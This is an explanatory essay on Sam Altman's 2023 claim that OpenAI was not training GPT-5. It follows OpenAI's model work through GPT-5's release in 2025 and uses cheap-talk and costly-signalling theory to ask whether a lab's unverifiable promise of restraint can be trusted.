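# Sam Altman's April 2023 statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5

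## The pause letter, Altman's answer and the first reactions (March and April 2023)

On 13 April 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the American AI company OpenAI, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the company was not training GPT-5, the expected successor to GPT-4, its newest language model, and would not do so "for some time". He was answering a question about an open letter of late March, in which the Future of Life Institute and more than a thousand signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nobody outside OpenAI could check Altman's remark, and it did not commit the company to anything. News outlets still reported it widely, and some treated it as a sign that the leading developer had slowed down. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

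### GPT-4 and what training involves

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 14 March 2023 it released GPT-4, a more capable model available to paying ChatGPT users. GPT-4 was then a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and Google was rushing to release a rival chatbot, Bard.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, and training determines their values. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training software slightly adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. This stage uses an enormous body of text. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions. In one of them, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it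 based on its scores. A training run is one continuous process of this kind on a large computing cluster, and for a frontier model it lasts weeks or months.

A company can be working on its next model without training it, because much of the work happens before or after the main training run. Before the run, engineers gather data, secure chips and train small versions to predict how the large one will perform. Afterwards, they test the model, refine it and build products on it.

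### The letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023, "the pause letter") is dated 22 March, but the press reported it on 29 March. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Someone shared the letter on social media while it was still under embargo, and pranksters added false names to the list of signatories. The list had more than 1,100 names on the first day, according to Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). By 5 May the institute counted 27,565 signatures.

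The signatories asked for a pause of at least six months in the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Other AI research would continue. The letter also cited a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The letter agreed and added, "That point is now."

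The letter did not explain how anyone would verify a halt, as WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) pointed out at the time. The institute went a little further in its FAQs of 31 March. It suggested using computation as a proxy for a model's power, so that a pause could cover training runs above some threshold, and stressed that this would affect only the largest developers' frontier runs. But setting the threshold at GPT-4's level requires knowing what that level is. Marcus, who signed the letter, asked in *A temporary pause on training extra* how anyone would know what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, given that OpenAI had published no details of its architecture or training data. OpenAI had also declined to disclose the training compute, citing competition and safety.

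Other objections concerned enforcement and motive. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Sundar Pichai thought a pause would be nearly unenforceable without governments, a view Bill Gates shared. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attributed Elon Musk's signature to jealousy of OpenAI, which Musk had helped fund and had left in 2018. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about the danger of AI, wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter was "asking for too little".

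### The GPT-5 clause and the first denial

WIRED quoted an early draft of the letter, which said the systems to be paused included "the currently-being-trained GPT-5". Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told WIRED that the company was not currently training GPT-5 and had spent more than six months on the safety and alignment of GPT-4 after training it. At 10:40 pm on 29 March, WIRED updated its story to add OpenAI's comment and reflect the final letter, which does not mention GPT-5. WIRED also told readers that an earlier draft had contained an error.

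Like the drafters, analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley thought a run was under way. In February 2023 they used Nvidia's financial data on sales of graphics cards, the chips on which developers train models, to argue that GPT-5 training had begun. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) noted that this analysis conflicted with Altman's later denial. The bank's evidence was weak because sales figures can show that a customer is acquiring many chips, but not which model runs on them or whether a run is the main one or a preliminary. OpenAI supported its denial only with its own word, and at the end of March the public had no document that could settle the matter.

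### What Altman said at MIT

Altman repeated the denial on Thursday 13 April, by video link, at an MIT event called "Forging the Future of Business with AI". Some accounts give 14 April, the date of the first press reports. The description of the recording, *Breakthrough potential of AI*, lists the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman, David Blundin and John Werner as the people he spoke with. ForkLog's *Sam Altman disputes reports that GPT-5 is being trained* (2023) embedded the video, which was titled "Sam Altman and Lex Fridman Round 2" on YouTube.

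Asked about the letter, Altman said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said an earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, adding that the letter was in that sense "sort of silly". The Verge's *OpenAI's CEO confirms the company isn't training GPT-5* (2023) made his wording of the denial famous.

Altman's "We are not" meant only that OpenAI was not training a model called GPT-5 on that day. Fifteen days earlier, Wong had given WIRED the same denial, and the sentence Altman was rebutting had been removed from the letter.

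The new information was in the phrase "won't for some time". This was a forecast, but Altman ran OpenAI and could largely decide whether it came true, so it was some evidence of the company's plans. It was limited evidence because it had no date. A training run that began in the autumn of 2023 would have been hard to call a contradiction, and perhaps so would one that began in July. Altman put a number on the forecast only in May, when he told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start within six months. He attached no condition to the April statement either, such as a safety standard that OpenAI would have to meet first, and there would be no consequences if the company changed its plans. Neither half of the sentence was a promise to the signatories or anyone else.

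Altman did agree with part of the letter. Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) quotes him most fully: "There's parts of the thrust that I really agree with." As an example, he said that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety between finishing its training and releasing it. He thought that "the safety bar's gotta increase" as capabilities grow. Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson* reports that he endorsed caution and more rigour on safety but said the letter was not "the optimal way to address it".

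The two six-month periods are easy to confuse, and the similarity made OpenAI look better. The signatories wanted laboratories to refrain from *training* a stronger model for six months, whereas Altman described a delay in *releasing* a model that OpenAI had already trained. A release delay keeps a model from the public but doesn't stop the company from training the next one. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* added to the confusion by reporting that Altman said OpenAI spent over six months training GPT-4 before its release. In the fuller quotation, the six months began when training ended.

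### What the remark left open

Altman's statement named only GPT-5, so OpenAI could have trained a large model under another name, such as GPT-4.5, without making it false. Digital Trends predicted in the same report that GPT-4.5 would arrive later that year, but it did not. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) noted that Altman gave no sign of pausing work on OpenAI's other neural networks, which generated images, transcribed audio and had in the past controlled robots. The statement also did not rule out preparatory research, including the small trial runs that engineers use to plan a large one.

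Altman himself pointed out the letter's most visible omission. He said OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised "all sorts of safety issues that are important to address", and that the letter had left them out. The Decoder's writer took him to mean plugins, which OpenAI had announced in March. A plugin connects GPT-4 to outside software so that the model can look up information that was not in its training data, run the code it writes, or take actions on a user's behalf. Plugins let the system do more without a new pretraining run. Altman's criticism therefore has some force, since a pause on training alone would not have stopped the kind of progress OpenAI was making that spring. It also makes his own remark harder to read as reassurance, because he was describing work that carried risks and that OpenAI did not intend to stop.

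The letter's signatories had asked all the leading developers for a public, verifiable halt of at least six months, and had defined its scope by how powerful a model was. Altman's statement was public, but it covered only OpenAI, for an unstated period, and offered no way to verify it. It also identified the model by a name that only OpenAI could assign. The institute had argued in its FAQs that a public commitment by all laboratories would relieve the competitive pressure on each of them. A comment by one chief executive about current plans could hardly do that, because a rival who believed it might just as well have seen a chance to catch up.

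### How people took it

Several outlets presented the remark as news of restraint, and a few exaggerated it. *OpenAI is not currently training GPT-5* (Daws, 2023) said that experts who wanted a pause "will be glad" to hear it, and a blogger who reposted the article asked whether this was part of the pause that the letter had suggested. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI not training GPT-5, CEO says in response to Musk 'pause' letter* said in its first sentence that OpenAI was not *working on* the next generation of AI at all, a claim Altman never made. A member of the MIT audience had already tweeted that there was "no gpt5 in the works". Muskaan Saxena's TechRadar column, *ChatGPT isn't getting an upgrade anytime soon and I'm...relieved*, welcomed the time to understand the existing version. It noted the continuing work on GPT-4, but its headline predicted a lull in upgrades that Altman had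 not promised.

James Vincent, who reported the remark for The Verge, made the best-known argument against being reassured by it. He described a "fallacy of version numbers", the belief that numbered releases mark definite, equal steps in capability. Vincent argued that phone makers have taught the public to think this way, though their numbers are mostly marketing, and that people now think the same way about AI. He wanted the debate to focus on what systems can and cannot do. By that measure, the absence of GPT-5 meant little, since OpenAI was extending GPT-4 by connecting it to the internet, other companies were building tools that act for their users, and a GPT-4.5 might come first.

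Vincent was right that the label "GPT-5" does not specify a level of capability. His argument is weaker when applied to training, because a frontier run occupies a large cluster for weeks or months whatever the company calls the result. If Altman was telling the truth, a listener who took "GPT-5" to mean "our next very large run" did learn something, but the listener had to assume that definition because Altman did not give one.

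Gizmodo's reporter was harsher and called the answer "something of a non-answer". He or she contrasted Altman's assurance at MIT that OpenAI planned to stay transparent with the company's refusal to publish how it had built GPT-4. The reporter also quoted his admission that OpenAI tends to "have to change our minds with new data frequently", and read it as an escape clause. That reading is a little unfair, because Altman was defending the practice of releasing imperfect systems so that the public can learn about them, though he was still describing a company that expects to revise what it says.

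Among writers on AI safety, the warmest response came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a weekly survey of AI news. His *AI 8 People Can Do Reasonable Things* (Mowshowitz, 2023) paired Altman's remark with draft Chinese rules that looked likely to hamper language models in China. After months of hearing that a pause was impossible, he wrote, the biggest American developer and its biggest foreign rival had each done something "not entirely unlike a pause", which he called "excellent news". He did not credit OpenAI with good intentions and thought that both had acted for internal reasons. But he argued that if a leading developer could hold off from its next big training run for whatever reason, people should stop assuming that none ever would.

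His readers were less impressed. One asked why anybody was surprised, since GPT-4 had come about three years after GPT-3 and OpenAI had kept improving GPT-3 in between. The same reader found a late start more worrying than an early one, because a GPT-5 designed after a year of mass use of GPT-4 would probably be a bigger jump. Another suspected that OpenAI was already preparing for GPT-5 and just hadn't begun the main training run, perhaps because it was waiting for better chips. A third doubted that OpenAI was holding off in order to do more safety work.

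Within days, the remark could be read either as a sign of restraint by OpenAI or as Altman's correction of a mistake in a letter he disliked. In support of the first reading, Altman was asked about a pause, volunteered that the next model was some way off, and spoke sympathetically about caution. The setting and wording favour the second. He raised GPT-5 to show that the letter's drafters had their facts wrong, and in the published quotations he never gives safety as the reason for not training it. He went beyond a correction only when he added that OpenAI "won't for some time".

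OpenAI's release dates support the same conclusion. The company introduced GPT-3 in June 2020 and GPT-4 thirty-three months later, so a gap between large training runs was normal. If GPT-4 finished training more than six months before its release, as Altman and Wong both said, then at least seven months had passed by the day of the MIT event, most of them before anyone had drafted the pause letter. The dates do not explain why this gap continued, but commentators soon found a possible reason in Altman's view that sheer size was no longer the way forward, which *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reported on 18 April.

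## What OpenAI said and trained before GPT-5 appeared (May 2023 to August 2025)

On 16 May 2023, about a month after the MIT event, Altman repeated his denial to the U.S. Senate, this time under oath. He was testifying before a Judiciary subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Altman would pause development for six months or longer. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not currently training what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to do so in the next six months, according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush version that went online the same day, prints Altman's answer as part of Hawley's remarks.

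### The hearing and the weeks after it

Altman told Hawley that the letter framed the issue wrongly. He did not want a "calendar-clock pause" and thought that audits, safety standards and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) mattered more. He asked whether OpenAI, after stopping for six months, would then stop for another six. This is a reasonable objection to a fixed period, although the signatories wanted to use the time to write shared safety protocols.

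His alternative was not very clear either. He spoke of standards that a model needs to pass "before training", but a model can't be tested before it is trained. He may have meant tests on the previous model or on small trial versions. Altman's *Questions for the Record* (2023), his written answers of 22 June to the senators, describes a safety board at OpenAI that reviewed models before deployment if they were likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, often because of the computing power that went into them. The senator had asked only about deployment, so OpenAI may also have had a check before training, but Altman did not describe one there.

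Altman thought that OpenAI would now and then come across something it could not explain and would have to stop, "but we don't see that yet". Hawley took this to mean that Altman saw no danger in the existing technology. Altman corrected him, saying he meant that he saw no reason not to train a new model, and nothing worrying enough to make the training itself dangerous. He had left open at MIT why OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but in the Senate he ruled out the explanation that the company was holding back because it thought the next run might be unsafe.

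Marcus defended the letter but did not fully support its main request. He told Hawley that it covered only "systems like GPT-5" and left other research alone. But he had taken it "spiritually, not literally", and did not know that anyone needed to pause that particular project. He wanted a moratorium on deployment until developers had a good case that a system was safe. He suggested that a company could release a model to a million or ten million people and find the problems before it reached a hundred million.

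Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opposed a halt. "The world won't wait," he said, and he worried that adversaries were moving ahead. Senator Cory Booker said "There will be no pause," because there was no body to enforce one, and "Nobody's pausing." Marcus agreed, and said he had signed to draw attention to the problems.

Booker said this shortly after Altman had told the same hearing that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Booker evidently did not regard that as a pause, and no one in the exchange, including Altman, suggested that it was. Hawley did not ask what OpenAI was training instead.

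Altman went further in June at an Economic Times event in India, where, according to The Decoder, he said there was "a lot of work to do before GPT-5" and "We are nowhere close to it." He said OpenAI was looking at new ideas it thought the model needed and could not yet begin concrete work. He also mentioned safety audits, but gave no timeline. In his written answers later that month, he supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, partly because disclosure would let policymakers see what developers were doing. No such rule was in force, so senators still had to ask Altman what OpenAI was training.

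### Arrakis

OpenAI was developing a new language model when Altman spoke at MIT. The Information reported in October 2023 that OpenAI had started work on a model codenamed Arrakis in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT became popular, and had scrapped its launch by the middle of 2023. Arrakis was supposed to let OpenAI run ChatGPT more cheaply than GPT-4 would. Success would also have shown Microsoft how quickly OpenAI could build successive large models, which was useful while the two companies were finishing their $10 billion deal. But the model ran less efficiently than OpenAI had expected, and Fortune (2023) relayed that this disappointed some Microsoft executives.

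OpenAI very likely trained some version of Arrakis between late 2022 and mid-2023, since its engineers could hardly have found that the model ran less efficiently than expected without doing so. This training quite possibly took place in the same weeks as Altman's denials. Arrakis was not GPT-5, so this does not make the denials false, but anyone who concluded from them that OpenAI had no new large language model under way was wrong. The public could not have found this out for another six months.

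The letter would have covered Arrakis only if the model was more powerful than GPT-4. The Decoder described it as a more efficient model at the level of GPT-4, which would have put it outside the letter's scope. Its name, like those of two other prototypes, Gobi and Sahara, came from a desert and alluded to sparsity, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. However, a leaker called FeltSteam had said that Arrakis could generate images and video as well as text and made fewer factual errors than GPT-4. If so, it was arguably more powerful, but a pseudonymous leak is weak evidence.

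### From Orion to GPT-5

Altman made his next substantial comments on GPT-5 in an interview that the Financial Times published on 13 November 2023, three days before the six months ran out (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans*, 2023). He said that OpenAI was working on GPT-5 and would need more data for it, both public data sets and private ones from companies (reposted in Today in the Markets, *OpenAI chief seeks new Microsoft funds to build ‘superintelligence’*). He would not give a release date. When asked what the model would be able to do, he said, "Until we go train that model, it's like a fun guessing game for us."

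This was a change from June, when OpenAI was not ready for concrete work. But the sentence about guessing only makes sense if the main training run had not yet started, and gathering data is part of preparing for it.

In March 2024 Altman told Lex Fridman that OpenAI had many other important things to release before a "GPT-5-like model called that, or not called that", according to Fortune (2025). On 28 May 2024, more than thirteen months after the MIT event, OpenAI said in a notice about a new safety committee that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, which it did not name.

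By the end of 2024 reporters were writing about a project called Orion, which they widely took to be the intended GPT-5. Fortune (2025) summarised the two main accounts, both from anonymous insiders. The Information reported in November that OpenAI was struggling to make Orion much better than GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for Orion, each lasting several months, and that the results fell short of its researchers' hopes. Orion was better than GPT-4 at some language tasks, but not significantly better at coding and mathematics.

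OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was charging 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, its existing model, and had not decided whether to keep offering it to outside developers long term. OpenAI at first wrote in its paper on the release that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, then deleted the line hours later without explaining why. Altman had already announced that GPT-4.5 would be the last model OpenAI built in the old way, by pretraining an ever larger network on ever more data.

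GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, nearly 28 months after the MIT remark. OpenAI presented it as a combined system that sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a model that reasons at length before answering. By then OpenAI's lead was no longer obvious. Fortune (2025) asked at the launch whether GPT-5 would put the company back ahead of Google, Anthropic and a growing number of Chinese developers.

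### Did the statements hold?

Altman's statement that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5 has held up well. No one has shown that in April or May 2023 OpenAI was training a model it meant to release under that name. Arrakis was a separate project with a different aim. Morgan Stanley inferred from chip sales that a GPT-5 run was already under way in February 2023, but that looks implausible given that GPT-5 appeared two and a half years later.

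It is harder to say whether OpenAI held off training GPT-5 for the whole six months, to 16 November 2023. The best evidence that it did is Altman's comment about guessing, which he made to the Financial Times in the last days of the period, but Altman also made the claim that the comment supports.

The doubt comes from Orion, because OpenAI has not said when the large runs began. It had to fit in two runs of several months each, with time between them to study the first, before the disappointing results reached the press in November 2024. It is unclear which run the notice of May 2024 referred to. If it was the second, the first may well have started in 2023, possibly within the six months. If it was the first, OpenAI probably did no large run during the six months, though the timetable would have been tight.

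Even an Orion run in the summer or autumn of 2023 would not prove that Altman misled the Senate. He said in May that OpenAI had no *plans* to start, which could have been true then even if OpenAI had made plans by August. OpenAI could also describe a run meant to test a new design as preparation for GPT-5 rather than as training it. Engineers make this distinction, but it leaves a company a lot of discretion over what to call training, since a trial can itself be large and take months.

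The change of name also makes "what will be GPT-5" ambiguous. It can mean the model that OpenAI intended to call GPT-5 or the model that ended up with the name. If OpenAI had started an Orion run in September 2023, expecting to sell the result as GPT-5, it would have been training GPT-5 within the six months on the first reading. It would not have been on the second, because OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 and gave the name GPT-5 to another system in 2025. The second reading also lets a developer make the statement true after the fact by renaming a disappointing model. The first reading is fairer, since Hawley wanted to know about OpenAI's next big model and can't have cared what it would be called. But outsiders cannot observe intentions, and by March 2024 Altman himself was treating the name as undecided.

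Many people understood Altman to be making a broader claim, that OpenAI was training nothing more powerful than GPT-4. He never said this, but it is the comparison that mattered to the letter's signatories, and OpenAI's record looks worse by that standard. Arrakis may or may not have been stronger than GPT-4. On 6 November 2023, ten days before the six months were up, OpenAI also announced upgrades to GPT-4, which presumably took some further training. Most people would not count an improved GPT-4 as a system more powerful than GPT-4, but a strict reader of the letter could, because neither the letter nor Altman specified how large an improvement had to be to count.

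### Why OpenAI was not training GPT-5

OpenAI had several reasons to wait besides restraint, and the shortage of graphics chips (GPUs) is the best supported. At the May hearing, Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that OpenAI was "so short on GPUs" that "the less people use our products, the better", according to Hendrix. He was rebutting the idea that OpenAI tries to keep children hooked on its products, so he had a motive to exaggerate. He was also talking about usage, not training, but OpenAI had to divide its chips between the two. In November he told the Financial Times that there had been "a brutal crunch" all year in the supply of Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for training. By then OpenAI had received some H100s and expected more soon, and he thought that 2024 already looked better. OpenAI announced in May 2024 that training had begun.

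Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, later said that GPT-4.5 needed more computing power than any one OpenAI cluster had, so engineers had to spread the training over several and change part of the software they had used for GPT-4. If OpenAI had the same limits in 2023, it could not have started its next large run without similar work first, whatever Altman thought of the pause letter.

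Altman's explanation in India, that GPT-5 needed new ideas, is harder to check but fits what happened. OpenAI later built a much larger model by the old method and sold it, but apparently did not consider it good enough to call GPT-5. If OpenAI had hoped to reuse the more efficient design of Arrakis, that model's failure would also have been a reason for caution in mid-2023.

Altman's comment at MIT that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending, which Meyer reported in April 2023, deserves less weight because it is a poor guide to what OpenAI was planning that year. It would explain the lack of a GPT-5 run, since a company that no longer believed in size would not need an enormous cluster. But OpenAI went on to train GPT-4.5, a giant model of exactly this kind, and Altman did not say it would be the last such model until February 2025. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been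 describing where he thought the field would end up.

There was also little commercial pressure to hurry. GPT-4 was a month old when Altman spoke at MIT, and The Decoder noted that OpenAI had not yet given most customers the version that could handle images and longer texts. Microsoft wanted cheaper models at the time, and the engineers on Arrakis tried for a while to build one. Waiting did carry a risk, since The Decoder expected Google to have the most powerful system by the end of the year.

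Safety may still have played some part in the delay. While in India, Altman mentioned audits, and OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. But he told Hawley that the company saw nothing that would stop it from training the next model. The shortage of chips and the unfinished research are enough to explain the delay without any decision to hold back.

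## What a declaration of restraint can do when nobody can check it

In the spring of 2023, outsiders had only Altman's word that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Economists call a statement like this cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin define in *Cheap Talk* (1996) as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". Farrell and Rabin think such messages can have value, though some economists consider them worthless. The value of a denial depends on how often a company would issue it if it were false.

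### How much a denial tells a listener

Suppose a listener thinks a lab is as likely to be training a new model as not. A lab that is not training always denies it. A lab that is training also denies it, with probability *q*. After hearing a denial, the listener should put the chance that the lab is not training at

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*)

If every lab that is training lies about it, *q* is 1 and the answer stays at the listener's starting estimate of 50%. If a quarter of them lie, *q* is 0.25 and the answer is 80%. The answer also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who shared Morgan Stanley's view that a GPT-5 run was under way might have started with only a 20% chance that OpenAI was not training. With *q* at 0.25, a denial would raise that estimate to 50%.

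The speaker's interests are the best guide to *q*. In Farrell and Rabin's main example, a company must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one, and only she knows how able she is. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will say she is able whether or not she is, and the company learns nothing from her answer.

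OpenAI was somewhere between these cases. A denial, true or false, would help placate people who wanted a pause. But a company usually wants investors and recruits to think its next model is coming, which makes a false denial less attractive. Farrell and Rabin also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. This suggests a *q* well below 1, though nobody can put a figure on it.

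The same reasoning may explain why Altman was vague. Farrell and Rabin summarise a model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which a speaker wants to exaggerate slightly. Listeners cannot trust a precise figure from such a speaker, because if they discount it, the speaker will inflate it further. They can sometimes trust a rough category, because the next category up would be a bigger exaggeration than the speaker wants. By this logic, an executive who wants the next model to seem a little further off than it is may be more believable when he says "not for some time" than when he names a month. But a vague statement is also hard to prove wrong later.

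### Can a declaration persuade rivals to hold back?

"Won't for some time" was a statement about OpenAI's intentions, and a rival might act on it. The game theorist Robert Aumann analysed this problem in 1990 with a game that Farrell and Rabin present as a story about two hunters. The game also applies to two AI labs that each choose whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

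| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Lab A races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both labs do best if both hold back, but a lab that holds back alone does very badly, so each needs a lot of confidence in the other. If Lab A thinks Lab B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 9*p* to Lab A on average and racing is worth 7 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above 7/8, or 87.5%, so the 80% in the earlier example would not be enough. A lab that starts from even odds would need to believe that a rival planning to race would falsely declare restraint less than one time in seven.

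Aumann thought declarations could not provide this confidence. A lab that plans to race gets 8 if its rival holds back and 7 if its rival races, so it gains by declaring restraint and being believed. So does a lab that plans to hold back. Both would say the same thing, so Aumann concluded that an agreement to hold back "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000).

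Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would still do "a good deal" to bring the players to the better outcome. They point out that the message is self-committing, meaning a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to carry it out. If Lab A is confident that Lab B will now hold back, Lab A gets 9 by holding back too and only 8 by racing. Lying therefore makes sense mainly for a lab that doubts its declaration will work. This reply seems good as far as it goes, and antitrust law gives it some support. The law discourages competitors from discussing prices with each other, which would be odd if such talk never led them to cooperate.

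The reply fails if a lab gains more from racing alone than from mutual restraint. If the lone racer gets 10 instead of 8, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. No declaration can change that, because a lab would race even if it fully believed its rival's.

Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) studies a harder version of the original game, in which two governments decide whether to build new weapons and neither knows the other's cost of building. Nearly every government would prefer that nobody build, but a few would build regardless, and fear of those few can be enough to start a race. Suppose that falling behind costs a government 1, getting ahead is worth 0.01, and the cost of building is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.9. Only about 1% of governments would build no matter what. Governments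 with slightly higher costs then build in self-defence, which raises the share to 2.3%, and fear of this larger group raises it to 3.7%. The process continues until every government builds.

Baliga and Sjöström then let each government first announce that it is a "dove" or a "hawk". If committed builders are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the probability of an arms race falls from one to nearly zero. In this equilibrium, moderately tough governments, which above all want to match the other side, call themselves hawks. Peaceful governments call themselves doves, and so do the most aggressive ones, which hope to arm against a trusting opponent. If both governments say "hawk", neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", they usually refrain from building, because most governments that say it are sincere.

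This result makes any particular declaration hard to judge, because the speakers most determined to race send the same message as the most peaceful ones. A listener who trusts the message is relying on such determined speakers being rare. Baliga and Sjöström's historical example is the 1935 naval agreement, in which Hitler's Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. The British knew they could not easily assess German strength and accepted the risk.

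The Future of Life Institute relied on a similar idea when it argued for a joint public commitment. It believed the labs would like a pause but kept training because they feared falling behind. If so, they were playing Aumann's game, and a joint promise could have helped. But Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Google's rush to release Bard suggest the companies saw a large reward in being ahead, which is closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

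The number of labs is also a problem. Suppose a lab has five rivals, each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, and one defector is enough to ruin the pause. The chance that all five keep their promises is only 59%. To reach the 87.5% that Aumann's payoffs require, each would have to be about 97% reliable. The institute's claim is plausible for a few labs that already trust each other, but much less so for a whole industry relying only on promises. The pause letter did ask for a verifiable halt, which would have made trust less important.

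Farrell and Rabin describe a firm that tells its competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Altman asked nothing of Google or Anthropic and did not make OpenAI's plans depend on theirs, so his remark is a poor test of whether labs can talk each other into restraint.

### Costly signals

A declaration is more convincing if it would be a greater burden to someone who did not mean it, which makes it a costly signal. Much of the theory comes from the study of war because, as *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* notes, war can result when states cannot signal credibly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two methods. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops.

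An AI lab could tie its hands by publishing a date before which it will not start a training run and agreeing to pay a penalty if it starts sooner. It could incur a sunk cost by leasing its main training cluster to other companies for six months, which would hurt far more if the lab secretly planned to train than if it did not. Altman did neither, and since OpenAI was short of chips, even a real delay may have been a small sacrifice.

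*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies these ideas to AI. It was published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Installment costs are spread over time, as when a developer accepts continuing verification of its systems. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them later. The brief's examples include investment in interpretable models.

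One of the brief's case studies compares OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees. With GPT-4, OpenAI had published a "system card" describing the model's risks and the company's tests. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought that researchers valued the card but that it did less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted the revenue Anthropic might have lost as an installment cost that made its commitment to safety more credible.

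The comparison is reasonable, but it makes Anthropic's delay look more informative than it probably was at the time. The public could not see whether Claude was ready, so a company that needed three more months to fix its product would have looked the same as one giving up three months of sales. The delay also concerned release, so it did not show that Anthropic was training any less.

Toner sat on OpenAI's board, and Altman objected to the brief. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, relays a New York Times report that Altman said in an email he had reprimanded her. He thought the brief put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the brief as an academic paper.

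Altman was right that criticism from a director carries weight, and the brief helps explain why. Directors can see much that outsiders can't, and they normally have an interest in speaking well of their company, so their criticism is more believable than the same criticism from a rival. Altman's reaction also suggests that he valued OpenAI's reputation for safety.

### What gives words a price

A company considering a false denial has to compare the benefit with the cost of exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. Suppose a lie is worth $50 million and exposure would cost $400 million. The lie is profitable if the chance of exposure is 10%, because the expected cost is $40 million, but not if the chance is 20%, because the expected cost is then $80 million. In 2023, neither the chance nor the cost of exposure was clearly high.

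The most obvious risk is to reputation. In November 2023, four members of OpenAI's board, including Toner, voted to dismiss Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner said in 2024 that after years of innocuous-sounding explanations, all four had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). She also said he had more than once given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (ITPro, *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup*). OpenAI rejected her account and said a later review had found that the board acted for other reasons.

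If Toner is right, listeners should trust Altman's unsupported statements less, including the one at MIT. But her complaints were about what he told the board. She did not dispute the GPT-5 denial in these interviews, although she had the access to know if it was false and a motive to say so. The affair also showed how small the penalty can be for a powerful executive. OpenAI took Altman back within days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

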